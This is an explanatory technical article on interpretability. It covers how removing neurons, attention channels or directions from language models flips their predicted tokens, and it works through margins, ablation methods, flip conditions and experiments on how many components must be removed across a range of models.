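# Changing a language model's answer by removing internal components: how much must be removed, and how reliable such edits are

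## How a model chooses a token and what it means to remove a component

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose the next token, the model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is a sum over the outputs of many thousands of small internal parts. Researchers can switch off some of these parts while the model runs and see whether a different token gets the highest score. They do this to find out which parts a behaviour depends on or to change the behaviour.

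For example, in October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by its researcher Cammarata that includes a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answers "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons chosen with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba". An attribution graph is a map of estimates of how strongly each internal part affects the others and the final scores. The effect depended on which neurons were removed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after that removal and 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons from the same layers.

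The damaged model's wrong answer, "Simba", is the result of the first of the riddle's two steps (the hero is Simba, and the killer of Simba's father is Scar). Small models make the same mistake with nothing removed. Yavuz gave 20 two-step questions of this kind to three models of between one and two billion parameters. Each could answer nearly all the individual steps but got only 11 or 12 of the 20 full questions right, and the typical error was to stop at the intermediate name. "Simba" is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-32B lost a fact, since the removal may only have stopped it from taking the second step.

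The essay's thesis goes well beyond this riddle. Cammarata, who calls the piece informal and a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can read most neurons directly, and estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. A technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. This section doesn't need to settle that dispute, because whether a neuron has a readable job is a separate question from how many neurons must be removed to change an answer. The second question requires an exact definition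 of "removing", but as Yavuz notes, the public write-up does not report which intervention removed the 18 neurons.

### The residual stream and the parts that write to it

Current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer usually adds to it twice, first through an attention block and then through a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) writes out the arithmetic for a small model with GPT-2's architecture, which has 12 layers and a stream 768 numbers wide. The layers only add, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the vectors added by every block. Removing a component is therefore well defined, because it means leaving one term out of this sum.

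A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. In the simplest design, it takes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers and passes the result through a fixed curve to get a single number, its activation, which varies with the prompt. It then multiplies its write column, a vector that is the same for every prompt, by the activation and adds the product to the stream. The Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models use a gated variant. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives its formula, which takes two weighted sums, passes the first through the curve, and multiplies the result by the second. A gated neuron's activation can easily be negative, and the neuron then adds its write column with the sign reversed.

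*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28, that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, so it writes in the direction opposite to its column.

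Unlike neurons, attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the current position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads a short vector at each, and writes the weighted average of these vectors to the stream through its output weights. The coordinates of the short vector are the head's channels. Like a neuron, each channel contributes one number multiplied by one fixed write column, so Oskin counts neurons and channels alike as single parts. The small model has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons and 12 × 768 = 9,216 channels, or about 46,000 parts.

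From here on, "component" means any part that adds its own vector to the residual stream, whether a neuron, a head, or one channel of a head. Counts of removed components are comparable only when they use the same unit. One head in Oskin's model has 64 channels, so removing three heads removes far more than removing three neurons.

After the last layer comes the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The model then compares the result with a stored readout vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison is a dot product, and its value is the token's logit, the raw score before scores become probabilities. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one piece per component plus a piece from the starting vector. In Oskin's accounting, apart from a centring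 term, the piece that belongs to component *u* is

contribution of *u* = activation of *u* × (write column of *u* · gain-scaled readout vector of the token) ÷ size of the final stream.

A component's contribution to a logit can be positive or negative. For example, a component whose write column points away from the readout vector of "Scar" lowers the logit of "Scar" whenever its activation is positive. Removing a component also changes the size of the stream, so the division at the end slightly rescales every other contribution.

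### Margins, odds and flips

Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The margin is the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of a rival token, which is the strongest rival unless stated otherwise. The clean margin is the margin before any intervention.

The model turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. This total cancels when two tokens' probabilities are compared, so the odds between them are *e* to the power of the margin. A margin of 0 is a tie, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, 2 about 7.4 to 1, and 4 about 55 to 1. These odds compare only two tokens. A token can be 55 times as likely as the next most likely token and still have a modest probability if hundreds of unlikely tokens share the rest.

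Goodfire's probabilities can be roughly converted to logit margins if they are ordinary next-token probabilities. With 18 random neurons removed, "Scar" had a probability of 0.91 and every other token had at most 0.09, so the margin of "Scar" over "Simba" was at least ln(0.91 ÷ 0.09), or about 2.3. With the 18 selected neurons removed, "Scar" had 0.24 and "Simba" had more than that but at most 0.76, so the margin was between 0 and −1.2. Removing the selected neurons therefore lowered the margin by at least 2.3 logits more than removing the random ones did.

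A flip is a change in which token scores highest. Some studies compare only two tokens, chosen in advance, and count a flip when the higher-scoring of the two changes. Yavuz compares the first token of the correct answer ("Scar") with the first token of the halfway name ("Simba") and does not count exact ties, which are common at the low numerical precision of the main experiments. The two definitions can disagree because a third token may score higher than both.

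A flip is also all-or-nothing, while the margin changes continuously. If the margin falls from 4 to 0.1, the odds drop from 55 to 1 to nearly even, but the answer doesn't flip. A fall from 0.1 to −0.1 does flip the answer, though the odds barely change. Flips also describe only greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token. A user who sampled answers from the model's probabilities would still get "Scar" about one time in four after Goodfire's removal.

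### Ways of taking a component out

Ablation means removing a component's contribution during a run by replacing its value with another. Researchers use three kinds of replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) formally defines it for neurons as setting the activation of each neuron in a chosen set to 0 without intervening on the others. Components in later layers still compute their own activations, but from an altered stream, so their values can change too. Mean ablation uses the component's average value over a separate set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's value on some other prompt.

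Activation patching uses the same method for a different purpose. The experimenter chooses a second prompt for its content and copies the component's value on that prompt into the current run. Yavuz patches the two-step question with activations from the one-step question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to which the model answers "Simba". If the answer to the two-step question then changes to "Simba", the copied values may have contained the name, or they may only have disrupted the old answer.

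Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean margin of "Scar" over "Simba" is 1.2 and that one neuron has an activation of 2.5 on the riddle. Each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin, so the neuron contributes 1.0. Suppose also that removing the neuron does not change the activity of any other component.

| Operation | New activation | Change in margin | Resulting margin |
|---|---|---|---|
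| None | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean ablation | 2.4 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Resample ablation | 2.3 | −0.08 | 1.12 |
| Patching from the one-step question | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Only patching changes the answer here. Zero ablation lowers the odds from 3.3 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, which makes the neuron look important. Mean ablation barely changes the odds, because the neuron's value is near 2.4 on almost any prompt and has little to do with lions. Both results are correct, so how important a component appears can depend on the replacement value.

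### One position in one run, or every position in every run

The operations above don't change the model's parameters. The experimenter overwrites a value while the model processes one prompt, and the model is intact for the next. Often the overwriting is limited to certain token positions. Yavuz intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. In a 30-token prompt, a neuron can write to the stream 30 times, once at each position, and this kind of ablation cancels only the last write. Whatever the neuron wrote earlier, say at the words "Pride Lands", remains, and attention heads can still carry it to later positions.

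To remove a neuron permanently, one sets its output weights, called its write column, to zero and saves the model. The neuron may still activate, but it adds nothing at any position of any prompt. This weight edit has the same effect as applying a zero ablation at every position of every prompt. The other kinds of ablation are harder to make permanent. Mean ablation also requires adding a constant to the layer, equal to the neuron's average activation times its original write column. Resampling and patching use values from particular prompts, so a saved model could at best fix one of those values for all prompts.

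A flip at the last position therefore does not predict what the weight edit will do. The edit may have a larger effect on the riddle, since it applies at 29 more positions. It also applies to every unrelated text. Zeroing Shone and Dunlap's neuron 2760 to erase John the Ripper from the model would also remove the neuron's support for the Gospel author.

### Three things that "editing an answer" can mean

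The least demanding goal is to make the model stop giving its old answer, whatever replaces it. One of the questions in Yavuz's set asks in which country the painter of the Mona Lisa was born. Qwen3-1.7B answers "Italy", and zero ablation of 12 selected neurons changes its answer to "France", which meets this goal. However, a change in the first token doesn't always mean the answer has changed. On a question about the ocean next to Portugal, zeroing 12 neurons only turned "Atlantic Ocean" into "The Atlantic Ocean".

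A second goal is to get a particular new answer. The wanted token must then score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and removal gives no direct control over which token scores highest. On the Mona Lisa question, patching 12 neurons with activations from the one-step question made the model begin with "Leonardo da Vinci", the intended answer, whereas zeroing had given "France". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also changed outputs by steering small sets of neurons, pushing their activations in a chosen direction, on questions that lead from a city to its state to the state's capital. Neither patching nor steering is removal in the strict sense.

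The third goal is to change the model's behaviour wherever the fact matters. If an edit has removed the fact that Scar is responsible, the model's answers should change in a rephrased riddle, in a plot summary, in a question about Simba's uncle, and in the middle of a long conversation, while its knowledge of other films stays the same. One flipped token on one prompt is very weak evidence of this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test, in which six neurons were removed from Llama-3.1-8B on randomly sampled prompts involving the article "an". The median KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones (zero if identical), was 4.99, a large shift. So a few neurons can matter across a whole class of prompts. But choosing "an" over "a" is a narrow grammatical behaviour,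 and facts seem to be harder to change. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

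## Theory: how much margin must be removed, and how many components that takes

A prediction flips when its margin over some rival falls below zero. The number of components that must be removed to flip it therefore depends on how large the margin is and how much of it each component supplies. A margin is the difference between two logits, and each logit is a sum of one contribution per component, so the margin can be split by component too.

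### A component's contribution to the margin

Let *t* be the chosen token and *v* a rival. Subtracting the contribution of component *u* to the logit of *v* from its contribution to the logit of *t* gives

contribution of *u* to the margin = activation of *u* × (write column of *u* · gain-scaled difference between the readout vectors of *t* and *v*) ÷ size of the final stream.

Oskin's centring term drops out here because it is the same for every token. A whole attention head has no single write column, so its output vector replaces the product of activation and write column.

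A component's contribution to the margin is what it adds to the answer's logit minus what it adds to the rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron promotes names from *The Lion King*, adding 3.0 to the logit of "Scar" and 2.8 to that of "Simba". It contributes only 0.2 to the margin of "Scar" over "Simba". A neuron that leaves "Scar" unchanged and lowers "Simba" by 1.0 contributes five times as much. The contribution also changes with the rival, so if the first neuron adds nothing to "Hamlet", it contributes the full 3.0 to the margin of "Scar" over "Hamlet".

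The components' contributions don't add up to exactly the margin, because the starting vector also contributes, and ablating components doesn't remove its share. Many contributions are also negative. In the eighteen models that Oskin examined, the contributions that lowered the chosen token's logit added up to a median of seven times the net contribution of all components. The supporting contributions must be even larger, so an experimenter may need to remove only a small part of them to change the answer.

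### The flip condition and the cheapest removal

We assume for now that removing some components doesn't change the activations of the others. Zero ablation then subtracts the removed components' contributions from the margin over every rival. The prediction flips when, for at least one rival *v*, the removed contributions to the margin over *v* sum to more than the clean margin over *v*. The same condition applies to other replacement values if contributions are computed from the change in activation instead of the activation itself.

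Under this assumption, it is easy to find the smallest set of components whose removal changes the answer. For each rival answer, one sorts the components by their contributions to the margin over that rival and removes them from the largest down until the removed contributions sum to more than the margin. No smaller set can work for that rival, because any *k* contributions sum to at most the *k* largest. The shortest list across all rivals is the smallest set.

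Moving a lower-ranked answer to the top can take fewer removals than moving the runner-up there. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2.0 and "Mufasa" by 2.4. If every component contributes at most 0.5 to the margin over "Simba", at least five must be removed for "Simba" to overtake "Scar". But if one component contributes 2.6 to the margin over "Mufasa", removing it alone puts "Mufasa" ahead of "Scar".

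*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) applies the same sorting argument to a related problem, finding the smallest set of input features that is enough to keep a linear classifier's decision. It points out that more than one set can have the smallest size. Likewise, there can be more than one smallest set of components whose removal changes a model's answer.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the number of components that must be removed. Each removal reduces the margin by at most the largest contribution, so the number of removals is at least the margin divided by the largest contribution. With a margin of 4 and a largest contribution of 1.5, at least three removals are necessary, since 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.67. The true number is higher if the other contributions are much smaller than the largest.

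### A worked example

Suppose eight components contribute 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to the margin over the only rival answer that matters. The last column of the table shows the case where the model recovers half of each loss.

| Components removed | Contribution of the last one | Total removed | Total after half is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
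| 3 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.40 |

With no recovery, eliminating a margin of 2 takes two removals, and eliminating a margin of 4 takes five. The eight contributions total 4.8, more than either margin, because the rest of the model contributes a negative amount (−2.8 when the margin is 2 and −0.8 when it is 4).

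If the model recovers half of each loss, a margin of 2 takes five removals to close instead of two. A margin of 4 cannot be closed, since removing all eight components lowers it by only 2.4. In general, if only a fraction *f* of each predicted loss occurs, closing a margin *m* takes as many removals as closing a margin of *m* ÷ *f* without recovery. Half recovery is realistic, as the chosen token's logit in Oskin's small model fell by only 42 to 50% of the predicted amount.

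A larger margin also leaves less choice about which components to remove. At a margin of 2 with no recovery, removing the largest component and either the second or the third largest is enough to flip the prediction (1.5 + 0.7 is 2.2). Removing the six smallest, which total 2.3, also flips it without removing either of the two largest. At a margin of 4, the components left out of a successful set must total less than 0.8. Every successful set must therefore include the two largest components, so any two successful sets overlap.

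### How the cost grows with the margin

If all contributions are equal, the number of removals grows roughly in proportion to the margin. If they are unequal, the experimenter removes the largest first, so each further removal reduces the margin by less, and the number of removals grows faster than the margin. In the worked example, doubling the margin from 2 to 4 raised the number of removals from two to five.

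How much faster depends on how quickly the contributions shrink from one rank to the next. The next table shows how many removals are needed for three margins, assuming that the largest contribution in each ranking is 1.0 and that there is no recovery.

| How the contributions shrink | Margin 2 | Margin 4 | Margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (every one is 1.0) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| The *j*-th is 1 ÷ √*j* | 3 | 7 | 22 |
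| The *j*-th is 1 ÷ *j* | 4 | 31 | 1,674 |
| Each is 0.7 times the one before | 3 | impossible | impossible |

The counts in the first row are one higher than the margin because the total must exceed the margin. In the second row the count grows roughly with the square of the margin, and in the third roughly exponentially. In the last row the contributions add up to at most 3.33, however many components the model has. At a margin of 2, the four rankings require almost the same number of components, so counts from uncertain predictions are a poor guide to how many components must be removed to flip confident ones.

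### What happens when other components react

The additive assumption fails for most components because later components respond to the altered stream. Some of these responses offset the damage and others add to it. For example, an early neuron might contribute only 0.1 logits directly but also drive ten later neurons that contribute 0.3 each. Removing it could then reduce the margin by about 3 logits. The lower bound would be badly wrong in this case because it uses direct contributions.

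An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by removing each component separately and measuring the full effect on the margin, including downstream changes. These effects may still not add up when components are removed together. Yavuz found that patching neurons in groups had, on average, about 80% of the effect predicted by summing their separate effects.

When the effects of removing components don't simply add up, finding the smallest set to remove can also become much harder. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the fewest binary inputs one must change to alter a classifier's yes-or-no decision. For a linear model, the time needed to solve this problem grows only polynomially with its size. For networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case.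 Their result concerns changes to inputs, but removing components is similarly difficult because hidden layers make the effect of one change depend on the others.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies switching off neurons directly. It proves that finding the neurons a behaviour depends on, or the smallest set that can produce the behaviour alone, is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. However, the proof relies on circuits that are themselves this hard to simulate. A single pass through a transformer is easy to simulate, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. Both papers also cover only the worst case, not how hard the search is in a typical trained model.

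### What normalisation does to the margin

Even if every other component keeps its activation, removal changes the stream's size and so rescales the margin. The exact result is

new margin = (old size ÷ new size) × (clean margin − removed contributions).

The factor in front is always positive, so it can't change the sign of the margin. The flip condition is therefore exact despite the division, as long as one computes all contributions with the stream's original size. Models that use LayerNorm also subtract the average of the stream's coordinates. That step is linear, so it also splits into one piece per component.

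The factor does change the size of the margin. Suppose the clean margin is 2, the removed contributions total 1.0, and the stream shrinks to 80% of its old size. The remaining margin of 1.0 is divided by 0.8, which gives 1.25, so the margin falls by 0.75 instead of 1.0. An experimenter who ignored the rescaling might conclude that other components had made up for a quarter of the loss, although none had changed.

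Strictly, normalisation rescales all logits by a common factor, which changes the margin's size but not its sign. Oskin describes the effect as a shift common to all logits, but such a shift would leave the margin unchanged.

The margin is still a much safer measure than the chosen token's logit. If the stream shrinks by 2% and nothing else changes, a logit of 12.3 rises by 0.25, while a margin of 2 rises by 0.04. Removals moved the logit and the margin in opposite directions in 3% of cases at the median on the model Oskin trained, and in up to 45% of cases on models trained by others.

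### A guarantee against flips when the output rows change

The flip condition can also guarantee that a change is too small to alter the answer. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proves such a guarantee for quantized models, which save memory by allowing each weight only a few possible values. The guarantee covers changes to entries in the output head, the matrix whose rows are the tokens' readout vectors, and assumes the stream reaching the head stays the same.

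For each row, we choose which entries may change and which values they may take. We then multiply the largest allowed change in each entry by the largest magnitude that the matching coordinate of the stream reaches on any input considered. The sum of these products is the most the row's logit can move. In the worst case, the winner's logit falls by its maximum while a rival's rises by its own. If these two maxima add up to less than the winner's margin over that rival, for every rival and every input, no combination of allowed changes can alter any prediction.

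A simpler version of the condition lets each row move by less than half of its smallest margin. A row's margin is its token's lead over the runner-up when the token wins, and its distance behind the winner when it loses. No two rows can then close the gap between them. This condition is stricter than necessary. With a margin of 1, the winner could move by 0.7 and the rival by 0.2 without a flip, even though 0.7 is more than half. Eamaz and Soltanalian used the half-margin version on a GPT-2 output head whose weights could take only two values. They identified 50,623 weights whose signs could be reversed in any combination without changing any prediction on 23,735 contexts.

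They also prove a version for changes to any *r* weights in the output head. The prediction can't flip if its margin over each rival exceeds the sum of the *r* largest effects that single-weight changes could have on that margin. Similarly, removing any *r* components doesn't flip a prediction if, for every rival, the *r* largest contributions to the margin total less than the margin. The guarantee is firmer for output rows because no component reads the output head, so changing it can't affect what other components compute. A prediction that fails the test may still not flip, because the test assumes the worst case for every weight at once.

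### An exact formula at the last layer

An exact formula also exists for one kind of removal inside the model. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, analyse directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the stream that lies along a chosen direction, whichever components wrote it. They apply it after the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the readout remain. For complete removal of the direction, the formula is

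new logits = rescaling factor × (old logits − √*d* × cosine × footprint).

*d* is the number of coordinates in the stream, and the cosine measures how closely the stream points along the direction. The footprint's entry for each vocabulary token is the dot product of the direction with that token's gain-scaled readout vector. The rescaling factor is 1 ÷ √(1 − cosine²), by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, when the cosine is 0.6, removing the direction leaves the stream 0.8 times as long, so the factor is 1.25.

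The prediction flips when, for some rival, √*d* × cosine × (footprint of the chosen token − footprint of the rival) is larger than the margin. This is the earlier flip condition with the direction replacing the write column and the length of the stream along the direction replacing the activation.

The formula assumes that the constant normalisation adds to avoid dividing by zero is negligible, and that any later transformation of the logits, such as the cap in Gemma-2 models, preserves their order. It determines which token appears only under greedy decoding, because under sampling the rescaling factor changes the probabilities even when the top-ranked token stays the same. The formula does not apply if the whole stream lies along the removed direction, since nothing would remain to normalise.

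In tests on eight models, the formula correctly predicted the first token on 96.1% of prompts, with 82.1% on Gemma-2-9B and at least 96.3% on each of the others. Dang and Ngo limit their claim to the last layer because at earlier layers an edit spreads through attention and no such formula exists. Feed-forward neurons in the last layer of a standard transformer also add their output after every other component has finished, so the additive flip condition is exact for them. It isn't exact for the last layer's attention heads, because the feed-forward block that follows takes their output as input.

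### Why reaching a chosen answer costs more

Switching the model to a chosen new answer requires removing at least as many components as changing its old answer to any other, because any removal that does the first also does the second. It can require more, because the chosen token must score higher than every other token, whereas the old answer is lost as soon as any one token scores higher than it. The two numbers are equal only if the chosen token scores highest after one of the smallest removals that change the old answer.

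Suppose the logits of "Scar", "Simba" and "Mufasa" are 10, 8 and 7. Lowering "Scar" by 2.5 changes the model's answer to "Simba". To change it to "Mufasa", the removal must lower "Scar" by more than 3 and "Simba" by more than 1, while leaving "Mufasa" unchanged. If the removal also lowers "Mufasa" by 0.5, the other two must each fall by a further 0.5. Any other token that would outrank "Mufasa" must also be lowered below it.

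Taking the largest contributions first no longer guarantees the smallest set. Removing a component that ranks high for bringing "Scar" below "Mufasa" may not affect "Simba", or may even raise it. Some answers may also be unreachable. If the other activations stay fixed, removal can't add new support for "Mufasa" to the stream, so it can help only by taking away support for rival names or by removing components that lower "Mufasa".

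Patching can raise another answer's logit more than zeroing does. In Yavuz's two-step questions, zeroing 12 neurons lowered the old answer's logit by a median of 5.4 and raised the halfway name's by 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, the halfway name's median rise was only 0.5. Patching groups of the same size lowered the old answer's logit by less (3.7) but raised the halfway name's by more (4.1).

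## Ranked removal: how many components change a prediction

The sorting argument finds the smallest set to remove only if every other component keeps its activation. In a real model, removing some components changes the activations of others, so only an experiment can give the true number. Oskin ran experiments mainly on the small model described earlier, which has GPT-2's architecture and 46,080 components. The test cases were the model's top predictions with a probability of at least 0.3. For each, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to the predicted token's logit, zeroed the top-ranked ones at the position where the model makes the prediction, and let the rest of the model recompute.

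The median number of top contributions needed to reach 90% of the net contribution of all components is 53. The required set, the shortest run of top-ranked components whose removal flips the prediction, has a median of 13 components. The sufficient set, which still produces the same token when every other component at that position is zeroed, has a median of 8.

### Why the count is 53 and not 23,971

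The number of components needed to account for 90% of a prediction depends heavily on how the total is defined. For the same predictions and contributions, Oskin got 53 components for 90% of the net contribution, 11,974 for 90% of the supporting contributions alone, and 23,971 for 90% of the total when every contribution is counted as positive.

The gap arises because most contributions cancel. In this model, the opposing contributions add up to about 20 times the net at the median. If the net is 1 logit, the opposing contributions total 20 logits and the supporting ones 21. The largest contributions need to add up to only 0.9 logits to make up 90% of the net. But 90% of the support is 18.9 logits, and 90% of the absolute total (21 + 20 = 41) is 36.9. Because most contributions are tiny, it takes about a quarter of the model's components to reach 18.9 logits and about half to reach 36.9.

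The figure of 53 is therefore less striking than it seems. Those components supply only about 4% of the support for the token (0.9 of 21 logits). Thousands of others supply the rest, and opposing contributions cancel nearly all of that support.

Leaving out the cancelling part makes sense if it depends little on the particular token. To check this, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but ended in different confident predictions. For the losing token, the contributions against it totalled 0.96 times the contributions for it. The ratio was 0.97 for another candidate token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight components that most strongly opposed the losing token raised its logit by only 0.3. So the model does not seem to suppress the losing token in particular, since the ratio is about the same for other tokens. Around three quarters of the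 cancelling mass is also constant, because it comes from each component's average output and not from anything at the current position.

The net count can fail too. Oskin trained several copies of the model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. In one healthy copy, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vector at every position. These vectors dominated the sum, so the count fell to one or two components. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94. The choice of threshold matters much less, since raising it from 90% to 99% increases the count by only 16 to 25%.

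### Removing from the top of the ranking

Removing the top 128 components flipped nearly all predictions, while removing randomly chosen components flipped at most 5% at every size tested. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another, so the replacement value mattered little for these top-ranked components.

The median of 13 covers only the 73% of predictions that flipped. Oskin looked for a flipping run only among the components that make up 90% of the net, and on the other 27% of predictions, no run within that set changed the answer. So only about 37% of all predictions (half of 73%) had flipped by the thirteenth removal. When Oskin removed the same number of components from every prediction, it took 32 to flip the median one. That makes 32 the more realistic figure for changing an arbitrary confident prediction of this model.

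The resistant predictions can still be changed. Oskin also traced each prediction backwards, starting with the top-ranked components and repeatedly adding the components that feed them until no new ones appeared. This gave a median of 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. Removing all of them flipped 98% of predictions, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size.

Removing more components can restore the original answer. For example, removing the top 10 might change a prediction while removing the top 11 does not, because removing the eleventh alters what the remaining components compute. In a separate check of every possible number of top-ranked components, this happened on 28% of predictions. A binary search can therefore miss the smallest number that changes the prediction, and on Llama-3.2-1B it overshot by as many as 25 components. Oskin instead tried each number in turn and stopped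 at the first change.

### Why the required set is only an upper bound

If removing the top-ranked components flips a prediction, the number removed is only an upper bound on how many must be removed, because a smaller set might also flip it. Oskin describes the 13 as components that the prediction "cannot survive losing", but the experiment shows only that removing all 13 together flips the prediction, not that each one is necessary.

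One reason to expect smaller sets is that the ranking uses only contributions to the chosen token's logit and ignores rival tokens. A neuron that strongly promotes both "Scar" and "Simba" would rank near the top, while one that only lowers "Simba" would not rank at all, even if it contributes more to the margin between them.

A run also can't skip components. If removing only the components ranked 1 and 13 were enough to change the prediction, the method would still report 13 unless a shorter run also changed it.

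Finally, the ranking counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so it can easily miss a component that acts through others. In one of Oskin's examples, the model predicts " have" with a probability of 0.33, and removing a single attention channel in the second of the twelve layers changes this prediction. The channel itself does little to promote " have", which isn't among the 999 tokens it promotes most. It matters because it feeds a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which feeds a neuron in the last layer that promotes " have" above every other token.

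The same bias favours late layers, whose outputs project more directly onto the readout vectors. The later half of the model gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half flipped 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the top 16 from the earlier half.

### How few components can produce the answer

To find a sufficient set, Oskin starts from the required set and zeroes everything else at that position. If the answer changes, the search adds back components that supply input to the kept ones until the model gives the original token again. It then drops every component that isn't needed to produce that token.

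For 12% of the 150 predictions, the starting vector at that position was enough to produce the token without any components. Oskin excluded those predictions, and the search found a set of components that reproduced the token for 115 of the others. Random sets of the same size reproduced the token for none of these 115, and the same number of top-ranked components did so for only 7%. A large set wasn't enough on its own either, since the sets from failed searches averaged 489 components.

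Eight components can be enough to produce an answer that takes 13 removals to change, because the two tests leave different components running. Keeping only 8 removes nearly all the components that oppose the answer, so a small amount of support can be enough. Removing 13 leaves thousands of others in place, including both components that support the answer and components that oppose it. Neither number limits the other. In the " have" example, removing one component changes the answer, but the sufficient set has 18 members.

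Removing a sufficient set also doesn't guarantee that the prediction will change, because the model may have a separate set that can produce the same answer alone. Oskin repeated the search from random starting points and compared the resulting sets with the earlier ones. On average, the shared members made up only 31% of the two sets combined, and about a fifth of the pairs shared no members.

### How much of the predicted loss occurs

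The ranking also predicts that the chosen token's logit will fall by the sum of the removed contributions. The actual fall was 42% of that sum with 4 components removed, 50% with 16, and 47% with 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, in which the remaining components make up for part of the loss.

These percentages reflect more than self-repair, because they describe the raw logit, which also changes when the final normalisation rescales the stream. They also leave out the rival tokens, so the margin may have fallen by a larger or smaller share of the predicted amount. Still, the shortfall is about the same at all three sizes, which suggests that an experimenter should plan to remove roughly twice the contribution that simple addition implies is necessary.

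Removing components can lower a token's logit just by disturbing the model's output as a whole. Oskin therefore measured specificity, the fall in the chosen token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits. A specificity of 5 means the chosen token's logit fell five times as much as the other logits changed on average.

| Components ranked by | Specificity with 4 removed | With 16 removed | With 64 removed |
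|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Size of activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Removing components ranked by signed contribution caused the least collateral damage for a given fall in the chosen token's logit. Ranking by absolute contribution works badly because it also picks components that strongly lower the chosen token's logit, and removing those can raise it. Ranking by activation picks highly active components, which may contribute little to that logit.

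However, the average covers the whole vocabulary, and most of those tokens are irrelevant to any given prompt. A removal that badly damaged ten closely related answers would barely change the average. High specificity therefore doesn't show that the removal left the model's related knowledge intact.

### Twelve models trained by others

Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve existing models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and 46,080 to 630,784 components. All the counts in the table are medians. The last column gives the fixed number of removals at which the median prediction flips. These values are coarse because they are all powers of two.

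| Model | Components for 90% of the net | Required set | Predictions with no flipping run | Sufficient set | Removals to flip the median prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 53 | 13 | 27% | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 12 | 8% | 6 | 16 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 6 | 7% | 16 | 8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 60 | 8 | 3% | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 8 | 7% | 4 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 22 | 7% | 2 | 32 |
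| OLMo-2 1B | 76 | 14 | 9% | 2 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 7 | 0% | 6 | 8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 136 | 26 | 1% | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 12 | 11% | 3 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 14 | 0% | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 9 | 6% | 2 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 34 | 14% | 2 | 64 |

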